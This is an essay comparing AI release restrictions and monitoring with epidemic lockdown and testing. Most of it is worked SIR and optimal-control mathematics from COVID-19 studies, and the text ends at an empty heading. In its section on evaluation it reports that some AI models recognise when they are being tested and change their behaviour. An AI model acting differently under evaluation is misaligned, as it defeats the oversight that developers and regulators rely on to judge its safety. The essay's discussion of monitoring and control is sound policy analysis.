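# Whether monitoring can replace release restrictions on frontier AI: the comparison with testing and lockdown in epidemics

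## Testing, lockdown and the same choice for AI

Release restrictions and monitoring are two ways to limit the harm people can do with a powerful AI model. A developer or regulator can restrict release by keeping the model from some users, barring some uses, or delaying the release. With monitoring, the developer lets people use the model and watches for harmful use so it can stop it. Governments had a similar choice during the COVID-19 pandemic. A lockdown reduces contact between all people, infected or not, because nobody knows who is carrying the virus. Mass testing finds infected people, and isolating them leaves everyone else freer to go out. A government may need less lockdown if testing finds more of the infected people.

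AI developers now face this choice in practice. In November 2026 Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, paused the wide release of new advanced models until it had better internal systems for flagging harmful use, according to WORLD's *Anthropic pauses widespread release of new advanced AI models* (2026). To judge whether to replace such a restriction with monitoring, one has to compare how much harm each would prevent. Epidemiologists have made this kind of comparison in detail, using a model that is almost a century old.

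### The SIR model and the reproduction number

The SIR model divides a population into susceptible people, who can still catch the disease, infected people, who can pass it on, and recovered people, who are immune. (The last group also takes in the dead, since they no longer infect anyone in the model.) It goes back to Kermack and McKendrick (1927), in *A Contribution to the Mathematical Theory of Epidemics*. Let S and I stand for the susceptible and infected shares of the population. Kermack and McKendrick used the letter z for the recovered group, and a capital Z for its share keeps R free for the reproduction number. The three equations are then:

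dS/dt = −βSI

dI/dt = βSI − γI

dZ/dt = γI

Each line gives how fast one group grows or shrinks. The term βSI is the flow of new infections. The transmission rate β (beta) is the number of people one infected person would infect per day if everyone else were susceptible. The product SI is proportional to the number of possible meetings between a susceptible and an infected person. Infected people recover at the rate γ (gamma), so they stay infectious for 1/γ days on average. People move only from S to I and from I to Z, so the three shares always add up to 1.

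Kermack and McKendrick greatly simplified the epidemic by assuming that everyone is equally susceptible at the start and that a single infection gives complete immunity. Their curve roughly followed the weekly plague deaths in Bombay in 1905 and 1906. They warned against using that fit to estimate the model's constants, because the Bombay epidemic did not strictly meet any of the assumptions.

The reproduction number R is the average number of people whom one infected person infects. R0 is its value at the start of an epidemic, when everyone is susceptible and nobody has taken any measures. In the SIR model R0 = β/γ, the number of infections per day multiplied by the number of days a person is infectious. As people become immune, R falls to (β/γ)S, where S is the fraction of the population still susceptible. R0 depends on the population as well as the disease, and King, Saad-Roy and colleagues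 (2026), in *Microbial Primer*, give a range of 12 to 18 for measles, depending on where it spreads. R0 is also an average, and infected people can differ widely in how many others they infect. In the SARS outbreak of 2002–2003, a few patients infected far more people than the rest did. When transmission is that uneven, a single imported case is more likely to cause no outbreak, but an outbreak that does take off can grow faster at first.

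An epidemic grows when R is above 1 and shrinks when R is below 1, because the second equation can be rewritten as dI/dt = γ(R − 1)I, whose right-hand side is positive in the first case and negative in the second. When R is below 1, an infected person infects fewer than one other person on average before recovering. If R stays at 0.5, 100 cases lead to 50 more, then 25, and so on, for a total of about 200. In general, with R fixed below 1, one case leads to 1/(1 − R) cases in total, counting itself, which is 2 cases at R = 0.5 and 10 at R = 0.9. When R is above 1, the total has no limit until susceptible people begin to run short. Lowering R from 1.1 to 0.9 therefore has a much larger effect than lowering it from 2.1 to 1.9, although both reduce R by 0.2.

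Exponential growth is also easy to underestimate. King and colleagues describe an Olympic swimming pool that starts with one drop of water, with the number of drops doubling every ten seconds. The pool is only about 1.5% full after five minutes, but it overflows after six. If cases grew this way, hospitals would look almost empty shortly before they ran out of beds, so epidemiologists argue for acting while case numbers are still low.

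An epidemic ends even if nobody fights it, because it uses up susceptible people. A population has herd immunity once enough people are immune to keep R below 1 without other measures. Setting (β/γ)S equal to 1 shows that the threshold is an immune share of 1 − 1/R0. *Modeling of COVID-19 propagation with compartment models* puts R0 for Germany in January 2020 at about 3, which would mean a threshold of about two thirds of the population. King and colleagues put the threshold for measles at around 95%.

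Infections continue after a population reaches herd immunity because the many people already infected can still infect others. Montes-Olivas, Kucharski and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring epidemic control policies using nonlinear programming and mathematical models*, ran the SIR equations with hypothetical values of β = 0.5 and γ = 0.25 per day, which give R0 = 2 and a herd immunity threshold of 50%. With no intervention, about 79% of the simulated population caught the disease. A lockdown does not create immunity, so if a government lifts one while most people are still susceptible, R returns to nearly its earlier value.

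The formula for R also shows how a government can lower it. Vaccination lowers S. A lockdown lowers β, since people who meet less often infect each other less often. Testing and isolation shorten the time an infected person spends among others, which has the same effect as a faster recovery. Because lockdown and testing both lower R, it makes sense to ask how much testing has the same effect as a given amount of lockdown.

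### Optimal control

Optimal control is the mathematics of choosing a policy over time to minimize its total cost within given limits. Engineers use it to steer spacecraft with little fuel. An optimal control problem has four parts.

The state describes the situation at each moment. In the SIR model it consists of the shares S, I and Z. These follow from the equations, so nobody can set them directly.

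The levers are the variables that the decision-maker can set directly. *Optimal control approaches for combining medicines and mosquito control in tackling dengue* distinguishes levers from state variables in the same way. For a lockdown, the lever is the restriction strength δ (delta), the share of contacts that the lockdown prevents, from 0 for no measures to 1 for no contact. The lockdown replaces β with (1 − δ)β in the equations. For testing, the lever is the detection rate λ (lambda), the rate per day at which health workers find and isolate previously undetected infected people. Both levers may change from day to day, so the solution is a schedule of their values.

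The cost is the quantity to minimise, added up over the whole period. In the simplest example from Montes-Olivas and colleagues, the cost at each moment is A·I + B·δ², where A and B are the weights given to infections (I) and to the strength of the measure (δ). Because δ is squared, two days at half strength add half as much to the restriction term as one day at full strength, so this cost function favours long, mild measures over short, severe ones wherever the disease allows it. Other functions are possible, but the weights matter at least as much as the choice of function. The ratio of A to B sets how much disruption is worth accepting to avoid one infection, and it has to be chosen because it cannot be calculated.

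The last part is the limit, which the state must not cross. For an epidemic this is typically the capacity limit K, the most cases that the response system can handle at once. If overcrowded hospitals were only a cost, the schedule with the lowest total cost might include a week of overcrowding in exchange for a shorter lockdown. A limit rules out every such schedule, however low its total cost.

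Modellers must choose which quantity to minimise and which to limit. Montes-Olivas and colleagues modelled the same epidemic both ways, first minimising infections with a fixed limit on total lockdown, then minimising lockdown with a cap on the number of people infected at one time. A 2020 model of COVID-19 in France took the second approach, with a cap set by the number of intensive care beds, and assumed the government could use both lockdown and detection.

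The schedules from such calculations are hard to follow exactly, because governments cannot ease a lockdown by a few per cent each day and people comply either more or less than planners expect. Montes-Olivas and colleagues add that if a measure might be weaker than hoped, the government may have to start it well before cases approach the cap. The same caution would apply to any measure of uncertain strength, including monitoring an AI model.

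### Restriction, evaluation and monitoring

A release restriction limits who may use an AI model, what they may use it for, or when they may start using it. Driving licences work in a similar way, since the law keeps everyone without one from driving, including the many who would never have had an accident. An evaluation tests a model's abilities, behaviour or safeguards, usually before release, as a carmaker crash-tests a new design before selling it. Monitoring means watching a model in use to find and stop harmful use or behaviour, as speed cameras and the police who act on their pictures do with speeding.

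The police matter in that last example because they intervene. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), from the US standards institute NIST, uses "monitoring" more broadly, for any measurement of a system in operation, including checks that a service is still running properly. Such measurement is useful, but it cannot replace a restriction unless somebody also intervenes, just as a positive test does not lower R if the patient still goes to work.

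In an epidemic, "testing" means testing individual people to find those who are infected, whereas in AI it usually means evaluating the model itself. The epidemic counterpart of an evaluation is a laboratory study of how contagious a virus is. Such a study helps a government decide how strict to be, but it does not identify who is infected. Anyone who proposes that "more testing" should make up for a wider release should first say whether they mean evaluation or monitoring, because only monitoring serves the purpose that mass testing served against COVID-19.

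Evaluation and monitoring also fail in different ways. An evaluation's judgement of a model applies to every user, so one mistake exposes everybody at once. Monitoring assesses each case separately, so a single miss lets one case through, though a blind spot that many attackers can exploit is much worse.

Rao and colleagues point out that most evaluations take place in controlled settings, that a model may respond differently to the same input on different occasions, and that no test covers everything people will try. Unlike a virus in a laboratory dish, a model may also behave differently because it is being tested. According to AAP's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks*, a press release for an assessment chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, some models can tell an evaluation from real use and change their behaviour accordingly.

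Evaluation can still inform decisions about replacing restrictions with monitoring. If it shows that a model is too weak to do serious harm, neither a restriction nor a replacement is needed. It can also show the opposite and so justify a restriction. Ortutay (2026) reported in *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, similarly wants mandatory testing by government agencies or licensed outside organisations, and a block on models that pass certain capability thresholds without matching improvements in safety. Evaluators can also test the monitoring system itself by sending it harmful requests and counting how many it catches. That count is probably the most useful evidence an evaluation can provide for deciding whether to replace a restriction.

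### What "replace" can mean

People who say that monitoring can replace a restriction may be making any of three claims.

The strongest form is full replacement, where enough detection keeps the number of cases under the limit without any restriction. In an epidemic, this would mean that testing and isolation alone keep hospitals from overflowing while shops and schools stay open throughout.

A weaker claim is that monitoring can replace some of the restrictions, with each improvement in detection allowing a calculable reduction in them. Anyone who makes this claim has to state the size of that reduction, and there is no reason to expect it to be constant. The first thousand tests a day may allow more easing of lockdown than the tenth thousand, or less. For an AI model, partial replacement might mean opening access to registered businesses while keeping anonymous users out.

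The third claim is that monitoring can replace the restriction as long as certain conditions hold. Health workers can trace contacts when there are a few hundred cases a day, for instance, but fall behind when there are tens of thousands. A proposal of this kind should specify its conditions, who checks them and how often, and how the restriction will be restored if they fail. A developer that runs a model on its own servers can close access again within hours, but it can't take back copies of an open-weight model, whose parameters anyone can download and run out of the developer's sight.

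## Controlling an epidemic by lockdown alone under a hospital limit

We need to know how much lockdown a country needs without testing before we can work out how much of it testing can replace. Charpentier, Elie and colleagues (2020), in *COVID-19 pandemic control*, calculated this for France in spring 2020, when mass testing was not yet an option there. They added hospitals and testing to the SIR model and searched for the schedule of measures that would never overfill intensive care and would have the lowest total cost.

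### The French model

The model has eight groups instead of three. Susceptible people form one group. Infected people outside hospital are split into undetected and detected, and so are recovered people, since someone who had a mild case may not know they are now immune. The last three groups are hospital patients, intensive care patients and the dead. Infected people enter intensive care only from an ordinary hospital ward, and they die only after they need intensive care.

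The split between detected and undetected cases matters because only undetected people pass the virus on. Charpentier and colleagues assume that anyone who tests positive isolates so strictly that they infect nobody. If I⁻ stands for the undetected infected share of the population, the first two equations are:

dS/dt = −(1 − δ)βI⁻S

dI⁻/dt = (1 − δ)βI⁻S − λI⁻ − γI⁻

These are the SIR equations with the restriction strength δ and the detection rate λ added. People can now leave the undetected group by being detected, as well as by recovering or going to hospital. The reproduction number becomes R = (1 − δ)βS/(λ + γ).

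For France, the transmission rate β is 0.436 per day. The removal rate γ is about 0.132 per day, nearly all of it recovery at home, so an undetected person stays infectious for about seven and a half days. These rates give an R0 of 3.3. Intensive care has roughly 12,000 beds, enough for 0.02% of the population. The simulation starts on 17 March 2020, when France's first lockdown began, with 0.5% of the population infected. The 0.5% is a rough estimate, and Charpentier and colleagues also tried values five times smaller and five times larger.

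To keep the problem manageable, Charpentier and colleagues assume that recovered people stay immune throughout, that tests are always accurate, and that age affects neither how people mix nor how ill they become. They also assume that people don't become more careful on their own when hospitals start to fill, so without a lockdown people meet as often at the peak as before the epidemic. Finally, they assume that the government always knows how many people are infected, including undetected cases. They call this need for full information the major drawback of their approach.

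### The costs and who chose them

The government in the model minimises a weighted sum of three kinds of cost:

w₁ × deaths + w₂ × ∫(1 − W)² dt + w₃ × ∫N² dt

Deaths are a share of the population. W is the level of social contact, equal to 1 in normal times, so 1 − W is the loss of contact on a given day. The lockdown applies to everyone who might still be susceptible or infected as far as the government knows, while people with a positive antibody test go about as usual. N is the daily testing effort, roughly the number of tests per person that health workers would need if they tested at random. (A further term of the same form covers antibody tests, which find people who have already recovered.)

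In addition to these costs, the model requires that the number of people who need intensive care never exceed the number of beds. The first term already penalizes overcrowding, which causes many deaths in the model, but Charpentier and colleagues added the strict limit because they thought overfull intensive care would also do great harm to hospital staff and the population at large. In the computation they replaced the limit with a heavy penalty, so the numerical schedules may slightly exceed it.

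Charpentier and colleagues call choosing the weights "a hard ethical task" and avoid it, using w₁ = 100,000 and w₂ = 1 for their main run. With these weights, one day without any social contact counts as much as the death of one person in 100,000. In a country of 65 million, the government would therefore accept one day of total isolation to prevent 650 deaths, or one day at half the normal level of contact to prevent about 160. Many people would choose different weights, and the resulting policy is "optimal" only for someone who accepts these.

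Changing the weights affects the exact numbers more than the general shape of the solution. When Charpentier and colleagues halved and doubled the weight on deaths, the schedule kept the same four phases. With a larger weight, there were fewer deaths, the peak was lower and intensive care was full for less time. But they did not try weights ten times larger or smaller, and people who disagree about lockdowns can easily differ by that much in the weight they give to deaths.

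### What lockdown achieves

Charpentier and colleagues first ran the model with no measures, then with the best lockdown and no testing outside hospitals. The table gives their results.

| | No measures | Best lockdown, no testing |
|---|---|---|
| Infected by the end | about 96% | about 73% |
| Infected at the peak | 33.7% | 2% |
| Deaths per 1,000 people | 9.8 | 1.7 |

Without measures, the epidemic ends after about 80 days. It peaks after a month, with a third of the population infected at once, and intensive care is over capacity for around 60 days. The best lockdown spreads the infections over about 500 days.

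By these figures, the lockdown cuts deaths to about a sixth. Charpentier and colleagues write in the text that it divides them by almost 100, but the model's rates support the table. About 1.75% of infected people go to hospital, about 65% of hospital patients need intensive care, and about 20% of intensive care patients die if they have a bed. Together, these rates imply that 0.23% of infected people die. With 73% of the population infected, that is 1.7 deaths per 1,000 people, which matches the table. A hundredfold reduction would mean 0.1 deaths per 1,000, which is impossible in this model when so many people are infected.

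In the same calculation, the lockdown saves lives almost entirely by slowing the epidemic so that fewer patients go without a bed, even though most people still catch the virus. Without a lockdown, the epidemic infects 96% of the population and kills 9.8 people per 1,000. It would kill about 2.2 per 1,000 if every patient had a bed, but patients in the model who need intensive care and can't get it survive for only half a day on average. The lockdown prevents 8.1 deaths per 1,000, of which about 7.6 would have come from the shortage of beds and only about 0.5 from the additional infections.

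### The four phases

The best lockdown begins immediately and at nearly full strength. Within a couple of days the government cuts contacts by 80%, which brings R below 1 and stops the exponential growth. The infected share peaks at 2% within the first month. Intensive care keeps filling during this time because patients arrive some time after they were infected.

For a short transition period, the government then eases the lockdown slightly but still prevents more than 60% of contacts, so R stays below 1 and the number of infected people falls. It has to fall because intensive care would eventually run out of beds if 2% of the population stayed infected. The government times the transition so that infections reach a sustainable level just as the last beds fill.

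In the third phase, which lasts about a year, intensive care is full and the government holds R at exactly 1, so the number of infected people, daily new patients and daily deaths all stay constant. The government can still relax the lockdown steadily, because the susceptible share S is falling. For R to equal 1, the permitted share of normal contacts must be 1/(3.3 × S), which is 38% when four fifths of the population are susceptible and 61% when half are. In the simulation, the permitted share rises from about 40% to about 80% over the year.

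The last phase begins when the population is close to herd immunity. The government lifts the remaining measures slowly, over a couple of months, because the virus is still circulating. Intensive care empties during this time. If no measures remain when the epidemic reaches the herd immunity threshold, and 1.3% of people are currently infected at that point, the SIR equations give a total share ever infected of about 78%. The gradual release brings it down to 73%, not far above the threshold of 70%.

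Charpentier and colleagues found the same four phases when they changed the starting number of infections or R0. The length of the third phase varied more. If better hygiene lowered R0 from 3.6 to 3.0, the period with full intensive care units would be almost 25% shorter.

### Why intensive care stays full for a year

The best policy in this model keeps every intensive care bed occupied for a year. Without testing, only herd immunity can end the epidemic, because the main run includes no vaccine. About 70% of the population therefore has to catch the virus eventually, and each infected person has the same 0.23% risk of dying as long as there are enough beds. A stricter lockdown that left half the beds empty would have to last longer, and it would postpone deaths without preventing many of them.

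The number of beds determines the length of the third phase. At the published rates, intensive care stays exactly full when about 1.3% of the population is infected. Since 13.2% of infected people recover or go to hospital each day, 0.17% of the population can catch the virus each day without overfilling intensive care. When the third phase begins, about 65% of the population still has to catch the virus to reach the threshold. At 0.17% per day this takes about 380 days, which agrees with the simulation.

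More beds would therefore shorten the lockdown. With 50% more, the calculation above gives about 250 days instead of 380. Charpentier and colleagues tested the effect by letting capacity grow steadily over the first two months until it was 50% higher. After 200 days, social contact was back to about 65% of normal, compared with less than 50% in the main run, and intensive care was full for a much shorter time. Total deaths also fell somewhat. But more people died per day while intensive care was full, so if a vaccine had arrived unexpectedly halfway through, the larger capacity would have led to more deaths by that date. The experiment also leaves out the cost of the extra beds and the trained staff they need, so it shows their benefit but not whether it justifies the expense.

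The case for keeping intensive care full depends on doubtful assumptions. The model treats a hospital with one free bed as being as safe as one with a hundred, but in practice staff tire, patients arrive in clusters and the count of infected people is uncertain. If R were 1.1 instead of 1 during the third phase, infections would initially grow by about 14% in ten days, and there would be no free beds for the additional patients. A real government would want a margin, and leaving a tenth of the beds free would lengthen the third phase by about a ninth, or six weeks.

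### Waiting until the limit binds

Other researchers proved exact solutions to simpler versions of this problem, and their advice about when to start seems to be the opposite. *Optimal epidemic suppression under an ICU constraint* (Miclo, Spiro and Weibull, 2020) uses the ordinary SIR model and assumes that a government can lower the transmission rate at will. The cost is proportional to the reduction, so preventing 40% of contacts costs twice as much per day as preventing 20%. The infected share of the population may never exceed a limit K, which is set by intensive care capacity. If 20% of infected people needed intensive care, K would be five times the number of intensive care beds per person.

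Miclo and colleagues proved that the cheapest policy has three stages. At first the government does nothing. When the infected share reaches the capacity limit K, the government suddenly imposes a lockdown just strong enough to bring R down to 1, then relaxes it as people become immune, so that the infected share stays at K. It lifts the last measures when the population reaches the herd immunity threshold. They call this policy "filling the box", after the rectangle that the capacity limit and the duration of the lockdown form on a graph.

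The proof has to show that the government should not intervene before infections reach the hospital limit. Slowing the epidemic earlier requires restrictions and only postpones the lockdown. Miclo and colleagues also considered speeding it up, and attached no penalty to doing so in their model to make the option as attractive as possible. This is also a mistake, because infections are then rising faster when they reach the limit, and the government has to impose stricter restrictions. They conclude that "flattening the curve", in the sense of a constant restriction that keeps the peak just under the limit, is wasteful because it restricts people before and after the peak, while hospital beds are empty.

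Their solution also gives the length of the lockdown as (S₁ − 1/R0)/(γK), where S₁ is the share of people still susceptible when infections reach the limit. This is the general form of the calculation for France above. The length depends strongly on hospital capacity. Miclo and colleagues plot an example in which R0 is 3.3, as in France, but hospitals can cope with 20% of the population being infected at once. The lockdown then lasts about twice as long as the average infection. With the French limit of 1.3%, it lasts about 50 times as long, so waiting and then locking down briefly is realistic only where capacity is large.

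Avram, Freddi and Goreac (2021), in *Optimal Control of a SIR Epidemic With ICU Constraints and Target Objectives*, reached the same three stages by a different method but found an exception. In their model a lockdown has a maximum strength, since people always have to meet to some extent. If even the strongest lockdown can't bring R down to 1 while most people are susceptible, infections will exceed the limit if the government waits until they reach it. It has to start earlier, at full strength, so that enough people have become immune by the time infections reach the limit. Avram and colleagues calculated the exact boundary from the shares of people who are susceptible and infected. Below the boundary the government can still wait. On it the government must impose the strongest lockdown at once, and beyond it no permitted policy can keep infections within the limit.

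This exception could easily have applied to France. With an R0 of 3.3, a lockdown has to prevent about 70% of contacts to bring R down to 1 at the start. Charpentier and colleagues mention a proposal by other economists to treat 70% as the most that any lockdown can achieve, which leaves almost no margin. If the maximum were 65%, the boundary formula with the French rates and a limit of 1.3% infected shows that the government would have to start before about 0.4% of the population was infected, so 17 March would already have been slightly too late. If the maximum were 60%, no start date would be early enough, because R would start at 1.3 and the infected share would peak at about 3%, more than twice the limit, even if the lockdown began with the first case.

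### Why the French lockdown starts at once

The two kinds of result differ less than they seem. In the French model, 0.5% of the population is infected on the first day. Without measures, infections at first grow by about 35% per day, so they would reach 1.3%, the level that intensive care can sustain, in about three days. A French government following the advice of Miclo and colleagues would have waited from 17 March until 20 March to lock down.

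More of the difference comes from which number is limited. Miclo and colleagues and Avram and colleagues limit the number of infected people, which a government can stop from rising on the day it acts. Charpentier and colleagues limit the number of people who need intensive care, which lags behind infections because patients first spend several days on an ordinary ward. A French government that waited until the intensive care beds were full would act far too late. In a calculation from the published rates that starts with no COVID-19 patients in hospital, the last bed fills on about day 12. By then around 14% of the population would be infected, over ten times the sustainable level. Even if all contact stopped that day, about ten people for every bed would need intensive care over the following weeks.

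When to start a lockdown also depends on how its cost rises with its strength. If the cost is proportional to strength, spreading the lockdown out saves nothing, so there is no reason to begin before it is necessary. With the squared cost in the French model, it is better to restrict contact mildly at first to avoid a severe lockdown later. Miclo and colleagues accept this point in their discussion, although they expect that a sudden tightening near the limit would usually remain optimal. For France, the form of the cost is probably less important than the lag, since three days leave little time for a mild start.

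The analytical models also count no harm from infections as long as hospitals have room, whereas Charpentier and colleagues count every death. Counting deaths does more to explain their slow release at the end of the schedule than their early lockdown, because starting early does little to reduce total infections if the epidemic ends only with herd immunity. Miclo and colleagues point out that the harm from infections becomes a strong argument for early suppression if a vaccine is likely to arrive soon. A government might also act early to gain time to expand its hospitals or improve treatment.

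A government never knows the true number of infected people, so it has to choose a warning sign that it can observe. Tran Kiem, Crépey and Bosetti, in *Lockdown as a last resort option in case of COVID-19 epidemic rebound*, looked for such a sign using a model of metropolitan France. The most reliable were daily admissions to intensive care and the number of occupied beds. To keep the peak at 10,000 beds, or 154 per million people, the government would need to lock down when daily intensive care admissions reached 7.8 to 9.5 per million, provided that hospital admissions had been doubling every 8 to 20 days. For a peak of 4,000 beds, the trigger was 3.0 to 3.7 daily intensive care admissions per million. Locking down earlier also shortened the time needed to bring the number of patients down to a chosen level.

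## How much lockdown testing can replace

With lockdown as its only measure, the government in the French model has to restrict contact for well over a year, and about 73% of people still catch the virus. Charpentier and colleagues then let the government also use testing. They fixed the detection rate λ in advance in some runs and optimised it in others.

### The detection experiments

Charpentier and colleagues ran the model with the testing rate λ held constant at 0.1%, 1%, 5% or 10% per day and searched for the best lockdown for each value. Raising the rate from 1% to 10% reduced the share of the population ever infected from 70% to 30%. At the model's death rate of 0.23% per infection, that means about 0.7 deaths per 1,000 people instead of 1.6. Intensive care was full for less than half as long, and the overall health and economic costs fell by half. At 1%, the epidemic was almost as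 large as with no testing.

Testing lowers the economic cost in two ways. It slows the epidemic, so the government needs less lockdown. People who test positive also learn that they will be immune once they recover, and in the model they are exempt from the lockdown from then on.

An epidemic that stops after infecting 30% of people leaves 70% susceptible, far too many for herd immunity without any measures. The virus stays under control only because the government keeps detecting 10% of cases a day and preventing about 25% of contacts. If the government stopped both, R would rise to 3.3 × 0.7 = 2.3 and a new wave would begin. With enough testing, the government can hold the virus down until a vaccine arrives, whereas with lockdown alone it spreads slowly through most of the population.

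Detection also has to start early. In another run, the detection rate λ rose steadily from zero to 20% over 700 days, and far more people died than with a constant 10%, although the average was the same. The number of intensive care beds helps to explain why. While intensive care is full, about 0.17% of the population catches the virus each day. At that pace, about 30% of people would be infected before λ reached 5% at day 175, as many as in the whole epidemic with a constant 10%.

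When Charpentier and colleagues optimised testing and lockdown together, the best policy started with extremely intensive testing and kept λ above 25% per day even after the peak. Intensive care never filled beyond a quarter of its capacity, and almost nobody died. The capacity limit determined the whole shape of the schedule with lockdown alone, but it hardly matters here. A mild, constant lockdown remained, which prevented a little over 10% of contacts. When they optimised testing with no lockdown, massive early detection could again end the epidemic quickly, so in this model testing can fully replace lockdown.

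Antibody tests for past infection had much less effect. They lowered the economic cost but hardly changed the number of deaths or the best lockdown. Recovered people don't infect anyone, so finding them doesn't lower R. Adding antibody tests to the other two measures in the optimisation changed the course of the epidemic little.

### The exchange rate between testing and lockdown

These runs show the effect of a few detection rates. The whole trade-off follows from the formula for R with a short calculation. Early in the epidemic nearly everyone is susceptible, so S is close to 1 and

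R = (1 − δ)β/(λ + γ)

Setting R = 1, so that infections stop growing, and solving for the restriction strength gives

δ = 1 − (λ + γ)/β

The table gives the results for the French values, β = 0.436 and γ = 0.132 per day. Its last column shows the share of infected people whom health workers find before they recover or go to hospital.

| Detection rate λ per day | Average wait for detection | Contacts to prevent (δ) | Share caught in time (q) |
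|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | no detection | 0.70 | 0% |
| 0.01 | 100 days | 0.67 | 7% |
| 0.05 | 20 days | 0.58 | 27% |
| 0.10 | 10 days | 0.47 | 43% |
| 0.25 | 4 days | 0.12 | 65% |
| 0.304 | 3.3 days | 0 | 70% |

Each additional percentage point of λ allows 1/β = 2.3 percentage points more contact, regardless of how high λ already is. A detection rate of 1% made so little difference in the experiments because it lowers the necessary lockdown only from 70% to 67%.

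Without a lockdown, an infected person infects one other person every 2.3 days on average, so R is 1 if infected people spend an average of 2.3 days among others. Some of them recover before health workers find them, so the average wait for detection can be slightly longer, which gives the 3.3 days in the last row.

The trade-off is easier to apply elsewhere when it uses the share caught in time instead of a rate per day. Since λ and γ are the two rates at which people leave the undetected group, the share who leave through detection is q = λ/(λ + γ). The formula for R then becomes R = R0(1 − δ)(1 − q), and the condition for holding it at 1 is

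(1 − δ)(1 − q) = 1/R0

The left-hand side multiplies the share of contacts that the lockdown still allows by the share of cases that detection misses. For France, the product has to be 0.30. A government can achieve this by preventing 70% of contacts, by catching 70% of cases in time, or by preventing about 45% of contacts and catching about 45% of cases in time. Each measure can be weaker when both are used because each reduces the transmission that the other lets through.

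To replace lockdown entirely, testing must catch a share of infections equal to 1 − 1/R0, the same expression as for the herd immunity threshold. That share is 50% for a disease with an R0 of 2 and 93% for one with an R0 of 15, which is in the range for measles. The effort required rises faster than the share, because the detection rate must be R0 − 1 times the recovery rate. That is 2.3 times for COVID-19 in France and 14 times for the disease with an R0 of 15.

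Measured per unit of q, the exchange rate rises as more cases are caught. Catching the first 10% of cases raises the permitted level of contact from 30% to 34% of normal, while going from 60% to 70% raises it from 76% to 100%. Catching the last cases raises permitted contact more because contact is already much higher by then, so each missed case does more harm. Those cases also take more effort to catch. In the French model the two effects cancel out exactly, so the exchange rate is constant per unit of λ, but they might not cancel out with another method of detection.

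The formula can overstate the benefit of late detection because it assumes a constant recovery rate. Under that assumption, someone who has already been infectious for six days will remain so for another seven and a half on average, so finding them then prevents as much transmission as finding them on the first day. If everyone were instead infectious for exactly seven and a half days, late detection would prevent much less. The required detection rate would then be about 0.42 per day, or an average wait of 2.4 days. Health workers would find about 96% of infected people before they recovered, but would prevent only 70% of transmission. A high share of detected cases can therefore be misleading if many of them are found after most of the harm is done.

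### Why some lockdown remains

The best policy keeps a lockdown of more than 10%, which may seem odd if testing alone can hold R at 1. Charpentier and colleagues write that the lockdown is there "in order to be safe", but the cost function could also explain it.

When nearly everyone is susceptible, the loss of contact is about equal to δ and the testing effort is about equal to λ. The model squares both, so the cost of a day is roughly δ² + wλ², where w is the weight of testing relative to lost contact. A simplified version of the problem is to leave out deaths and find the cheapest combination that holds R at 1. Substituting the formula for δ and setting the derivative to zero gives δ = wβλ, and from this

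λ = (1 − γ/β)/(wβ + 1/β)

The table gives the solution for three weights. Charpentier and colleagues used w = 1, which means that testing a tenth of the population in a day counts as much as preventing a tenth of contacts. The same amount of testing counts as much as preventing about a third of contacts with w = 10, and all of them with w = 100.

| Weight of testing (w) | Detection rate λ per day | Contacts prevented (δ) | Daily cost compared with lockdown alone |
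|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.26 | 0.11 | 16% |
| 10 | 0.10 | 0.46 | 66% |
| 100 | 0.015 | 0.66 | 95% |

The first row is close to the published optimum, so the simplified problem seems to capture the main reason for the remaining lockdown. Because the cost of lockdown rises with the square of its strength, preventing 11% of contacts costs only a little over 1% as much as preventing all of them. It also allows the government to lower λ from 0.304 to 0.26, the range where testing is most expensive. The combination costs about 16% less than testing alone. If the cost of lockdown were proportional to its strength, the same calculation would give no lockdown for any w below about 3.8. The squared cost is plausible for mild restrictions, since people can probably give up their least important meetings without much loss. But the remaining 10% lockdown reflects the form of the cost function more than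 any weakness of testing.

The other rows matter more for a real decision. The virus and the effect of each detected case are the same in all three, and only the cost of detection differs. Yet the best policy ranges from almost no lockdown to almost as much lockdown as without testing. With w = 100, adding the best amount of testing reduces the daily cost by only 5%. Whether testing can replace lockdown therefore depends as much on its cost as on how well it works.

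The government also has to bear that burden for as long as most people remain susceptible. Charpentier and colleagues compared policies over 700 days, which they take to represent a vaccine arriving within two years. With their weights, the advantage of testing probably doesn't depend on that cutoff. The 1.7 deaths per 1,000 people under lockdown alone count as much as 170 days without any social contact. A day of the best combination at w = 1 counts as much as 0.08 such days. The government could therefore continue it for about six years before it counted as much as those deaths, even leaving out the long lockdown that it avoids. With w = 100, it could continue for only about a year.

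### How many tests this takes

The model counts tests as if health workers chose people at random, so finding a quarter of infected people each day (λ = 0.25) means testing a quarter of everyone not yet known to be infected or immune. In France, which has about 67 million people, that is almost 17 million tests a day. Each additional percentage point of λ takes about 670,000 more daily tests and allows 2.3 percentage points more contact. Charpentier and colleagues call fully random testing rather unrealistic, and they describe their cost as the cost of detection, which can include tracing as well as testing.

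Tracing can reduce the number of tests a great deal, because the recent contacts of an infected person are much more likely to be infected than a random passer-by. Alvarez, Argente and Lippi (2021), in *A Simple Planning Problem for COVID-19 Lock-down, Testing, and Tracing*, included this effect in an economic model of the pandemic. Their *Online Appendix* (2020) gives the work needed to find T infected people as

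T × ((S + X)/X)^(1 − ζ)

Here X is the share of the population that is infected and not in quarantine, and ζ (zeta) measures tracing quality from 0 to 1. With ζ = 0, health workers search at random, so if one person in 200 is infected, they need 200 tests per case. With ζ = 1, they need one test per case, however rare the infection is.

For France with 0.5% of the population infected, a detection rate of 0.25 means finding about 84,000 people a day. By this formula, that takes almost 17 million daily tests if testing is random (ζ = 0), about 1.2 million at ζ = 0.5 and 84,000 at ζ = 1. The difference grows as the epidemic shrinks. If only 0.05% of people are infected, random testing still takes almost 17 million tests a day for the same detection rate, whereas tracing with ζ = 0.5 takes about 370,000. A government that relies on tracing therefore needs fewer tests if it keeps infections low.

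Money might not be the main obstacle even for random testing. Piguillem and Shi (2020), in *Optimal COVID-19 Quarantine and Testing Policies*, modelled a system for Italy in which everyone first takes a quick $5 test, and those who test positive take a more accurate $50 one. They added a cost that rises steeply with the share of the population tested, to represent stretched capacity. With that cost included, testing a quarter of the population would use up about 5% of the country's output that day, of which the tests themselves would account for less than 2 percentage points. Charpentier and colleagues, by assuming w = 1, in effect treated testing that many people as no better than losing a quarter of all social contact. That assumption looks cautious compared with Piguillem and Shi's estimate, provided that the laboratories, staff and tests exist.

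### What other planning models find

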